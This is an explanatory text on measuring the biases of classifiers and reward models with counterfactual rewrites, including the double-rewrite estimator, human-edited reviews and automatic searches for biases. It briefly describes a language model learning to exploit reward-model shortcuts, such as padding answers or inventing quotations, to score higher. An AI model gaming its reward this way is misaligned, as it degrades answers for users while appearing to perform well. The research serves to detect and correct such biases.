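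Brown spots on the skin around a lesion can indicate years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but DeGrave and colleagues found no established diagnostic guideline that uses them. A classifier meant to estimate a person's overall risk could reasonably use them, but one meant to judge the lesion itself might miss a melanoma on otherwise clear skin if it relied on them. Its developers would need to measure how many melanomas it misses in patients without such spots.

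## Text classifiers and reward models

The same test works on text. A language model rewrites a passage to change one attribute, such as its length, tone or politeness, and a classifier scores both versions. If the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative, making a review longer without changing its opinions should not change the score, so a consistent change suggests that the classifier uses length as a shortcut.

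For text, a written instruction replaces the attribute direction, and the investigator can compare the two versions to see every word that changed. But language models that rewrite text also make off-target changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, told GPT-4o to adjust one attribute and change nothing else. It also corrected typos, removed web formatting codes and made the tone slightly more formal. When a passage was a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it. Some attributes also don't apply to every passage. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, the result asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

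### Edited reviews written by people

People can write the edited versions instead, which is slow but gives a standard for judging automatic methods. In *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), paid workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambience or noise) became good, bad or unmentioned. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

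The ratings show how much each aspect affects human readers' judgments, and a classifier's outputs on the same texts show how much it affects the classifier's predictions. The table compares the two for BERT, a small language model trained here to predict the star ratings.

| Aspect changed from bad to good | Change in people's rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
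| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and the effects fall in the same order in both. But BERT responds about 45% more strongly to service than people do. It may have learned that bad service often goes with bad food, and so may treat a rude waiter as a sign of a poor meal.

They then tested several methods that estimate these effects without an edited text, most of which use the network's internal numbers. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired aspects and compares the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline had an advantage because some of the other methods were not given the value the aspect was changing to.

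Human edits are not perfect counterfactuals either. Many workers had to replace much of the review to reach the goal, and the labels cover only four aspects. If workers tended to write more bluntly than the original reviewers, the "true" effects would include the effect of bluntness.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had language models write the edits, using a prompt that names the aspect to change and the aspects to hold fixed. They checked the estimates against the human edits for 24 kinds of change and five classifiers, and found them strong. Averaging over several counterfactuals for each review improved every method they tried. Averaging reduces random variation between rewrites, but it doesn't remove changes that appear in every rewrite, such as corrected spelling.

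Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark that uses passages written by GPT-4 as the correct counterfactuals. This is a weaker check than *CEBaB* because a rewriter whose edits resemble GPT-4's will look more accurate than it is.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred, and adjust the network until the preferred answers score higher. If the two answers score *r₁* and *r₂*, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is

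1 / (1 + e^(−(*r₁* − *r₂*))).

A lead of one point therefore means a probability of 73%.

Developers train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. A shortcut in the reward model can therefore do more harm than one in an ordinary classifier, because the language model may learn to exploit it. For example, if people often chose the longer answer because it contained more useful information, the reward model might learn to reward length itself, and the language model would then learn to pad its answers.

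Besides the preference labels, such tendencies can come from the existing language model on which developers usually build a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trace differences in the values that ten public reward models favour to the language models they were built on.

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would confuse length with helpfulness, while rewriting the answers brings in the rewriter's off-target changes.

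### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original, so that the unintended changes the rewriter tends to make appear in both texts.

Let *R(y)* be the reward for text *y*, and let *Re(y, 1)* and *Re(y, 0)* be rewrites of *y* with and without the tested attribute. For a text that starts without the attribute, the estimated effect is

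*R(Re(y, 1))* − *R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))*.

For a text that starts with it, the estimate is

*R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1))* − *R(Re(y, 0))*.

The sensitivity is the average over all the texts. Averages for each starting group are also useful, because making a rude answer polite may have a different effect from making a polite one rude.

In a hypothetical example, politeness adds 0.3 to the reward and correct spelling adds 0.5. All the original answers contain typos, which the rewriter always corrects.

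| Original answer | Original reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of politeness, single rewrite | Effect of politeness, double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 2.0 | 2.8 (polite) | 2.5 (rude) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Polite | 2.3 | 2.5 (rude) | 2.8 (polite) | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The single rewrite gives the wrong value for both texts, and the wrong sign for the polite one. With equal numbers of rude and polite answers, the two errors would cancel and the average would be 0.3. If three-quarters of the answers were rude, the average would be 0.55. The errors also don't cancel if typos are more common in one group than the other. The double rewrite gives 0.3 in all these cases.

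The method assumes that the rewriter's off-target changes add an amount to the reward that does not depend on the tested attribute. It also assumes that these changes follow the same pattern in every rewrite, whichever way the attribute changes and whether the rewrite is the first or the second. Their expected contribution is then the same for both rewards, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is correct on average and converges on the true effect as the number of texts grows.

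The second assumption fails when a side effect depends on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. Suppose the rewriter makes an answer longer whenever it makes it polite and shorter whenever it makes it rude, and the extra length adds 0.2 to the score. The double rewrite then gives an effect of 0.5 instead of 0.3, because it cancels only the changes the rewriter makes to every text and leaves in those it makes only when adding the attribute.

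### Tests of the double rewrite

To test the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, as did a second rewrite that began with a vowel again. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, therefore attributes a loss of 2.0 points to the vowel. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, gives an effect of zero. Over the whole collection, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew with the share of misspelled words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

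Another test used a sentiment classifier as the "reward model" and length as the tested attribute. The experimenters selected sets of about 9,000 reviews, starting with one in which long reviews were equally common among positive and negative reviews and ending with one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. Across these sets, the plain difference in average scores between long and short reviews changed greatly. The effect estimated with a single rewrite grew more negative but stayed small, and the estimate from the double rewrite hardly changed.

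The typo test suits the method because GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it changes the first letter. The test does not show how the estimate behaves when the side effects depend on the direction of the edit.

On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length and complexity than the plain difference in averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards long answers may be an artefact of the simpler measurement. The developers of one reward model had designed it to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. The newer model had improved less on length than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

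Eight randomly chosen examples show the size of the correction. They are answers to questions from an online forum, scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. The estimated average effect of greater length on the reward is 0.019 with the single rewrite and 0.002 with the double rewrite, while most of the rewards lie between 0.08 and 0.17. Eight texts are too few for a reliable estimate, but in three of them the double rewrite reverses the sign of the effect. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

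### Comparing reward models with people

A reward model's response to an attribute is not necessarily a flaw, since people may like the attribute. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore showed double-rewritten pairs to people as well as to models. It tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The human preference for each pair was the majority judgment of three people.

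Across the five attributes, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the four reward models tested disagreed with it on more than 50% of pairs. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people preferred lists about as often as the reward models did. Without the human comparison, the models' preference would look like a severe bias.

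The preference data may partly explain this. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time, so a network could have learned to treat jargon as a weak sign of quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with edited training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the original preference. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. This supports the diagnosis for jargon and vagueness. Both answers in each test pair were rewrites, so learning to mark down rewritten text would not have produced this improvement.

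Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had rewarded lists as often as people preferred them, and flattery less often, so training against these attributes moved the models further from human preferences. Measuring only the models' sensitivity would have made the weaker response to lists look like a success.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five strong, newer reward models still favoured length, flattery and overconfidence. Some also responded to the order of the answers and to the style of particular language models. A simple correction to the network's internal numbers reduced some of these biases without making the rewards worse, but did not work on others.

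### Automatic searches for biases

These studies tested attributes that somebody already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the attributes. They define a bias as an attribute that raises the average reward but makes an answer worse in the opinion of a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search then works as follows:

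1. A language model reads a set of answers with their rewards and suggests attributes that the high-scoring ones share.
2. Another model rewrites answers to have each attribute or to lack it, and the reward model and the judge compare the two versions.
3. The search keeps the attributes that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, and a language model proposes variations on them.
4. After several rounds, rewriters from three different companies repeat the test on new prompts.

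Both versions come from a rewriter, so some of its side effects should cancel out, as in the double rewrite. Using three rewriters in the last step gives further protection against them, since the three are less likely to share a side effect.

The search covered 20 topics and one reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major benchmark at the time. It produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed a final test on unseen prompts. The strangest was that the model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words. This candidate began as spelling errors, suggested by a typo in one sampled answer, but spelling errors lowered the score. Variations on the idea led to repeated words, then extra spaces, then triple spaces. A short program could insert the spaces without changing any words, which would rule out the rewriter as the cause.

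The reward model's preference for invented details matters more in practice. For questions about events that never happened, it favoured answers with a made-up quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general and found that they raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time. By the formula above, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a 93% chance that people would prefer that answer.

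Some of the ten biases are less clearly faults. One is suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional, which counts as a bias only because the judge preferred answers without that suggestion.

To see what the search might miss, they added artificial biases to a reward model's scores. The first step was most likely to suggest the right attribute when many of the sampled answers had it and many did not. It is unlikely to suggest an attribute that no sampled answer contains, although later variations may reach one, as happened with triple spaces. They did not retrain the reward model, so they did not confirm these biases by repairing them. They note that a language model might never learn to exploit triple spaces, because it would rarely produce them.

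He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead trained a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. They checked each explanation by having a rewriter add the named attribute to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. They then trained the model on the explanations that passed both tests. Each test compares a rewrite with an original, so other changes the rewriter tends to make can affect the result. If the rewriter tends to improve every text, the first test becomes easier to pass but the second becomes harder, so requiring both gives some protection.

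For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. About 25% would pass if each rewrite raised or lowered the reward at random, so the trained explainer is informative, though about half its explanations still fail.

Using the explainer on 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including biases toward padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's own details and precise statements of uncertainty. They then fine-tuned three reward models on pairs in which one of these attributes had been added to the rejected answer, and compared this with fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

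| Reward model | Resistance to misleading answers: before / ordinary data / targeted data | Second bias benchmark: before / ordinary / targeted | General ability: before / ordinary / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

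On the first benchmark, ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so comparing only with the untrained model would have greatly exaggerated the benefit of knowing the biases. The second benchmark gives stronger evidence of that benefit for two of the models, because most of their gain came only with the targeted data. For Skywork, the difference between the two kinds of data is too small to mean much.

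These benchmarks contain many kinds of misleading answers, so a higher score does not show that the reward model responds less to each of the six attributes. Repeating the original rewrites after retraining, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their five attributes, tests this more directly.

### Double edits of images

Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite only on text, but the estimator doesn't require text. An investigator could edit a picture to lengthen a person's hair, edit the result to shorten it again, and compare the classifier's scores for the two edited pictures. Both should then contain smoothing, lost detail and other traces of the generator, including traces that are absent when the generator reproduces a picture without editing it.

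The main obstacle is that image editors often have side effects that depend on the direction of the edit. In the earlier example, lengthening hair also added make-up to 30% of faces, which inflated the measured effect of hair from 0.12 to 0.18. The double edit still gives 0.18 if shortening the hair removes the make-up, but the effect of make-up cancels if the editor adds it to the same share of faces in both directions. Side effects that the editor learned from correlations in photographs probably reverse with the edit, so they would not cancel.

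Each pass through the editor also adds damage, and one of the two pictures has had one more pass than the other. Suppose each pass lowers the score for "woman" by 0.05. For people who start with short hair, the short-haired picture is the one edited twice, so the estimated effect of long hair is 0.05 too high. For people who start with long hair, it is 0.05 too low. The investigator should edit equal numbers of each group so that these errors cancel in the average, which they do if the damage is the same for both groups.

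Effects may also fail to add for a classifier, because a probability already close to 1 can rise only slightly, whereas a reward has no fixed maximum. Using the network's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, avoids this ceiling, but the effects still will not add if hair and make-up really interact.

An investigator could adapt the typo experiment to check a double edit of images. They would blur only the photographs of people with long hair, by increasing amounts, and repeat the measurement each time. If the method works, the estimated effect of hair length should stay the same however strong the blur. As with the typos, this test would not detect side effects that depend on the direction of the edit, such as the make-up, so people or attribute detectors would still have to compare the two edited pictures.
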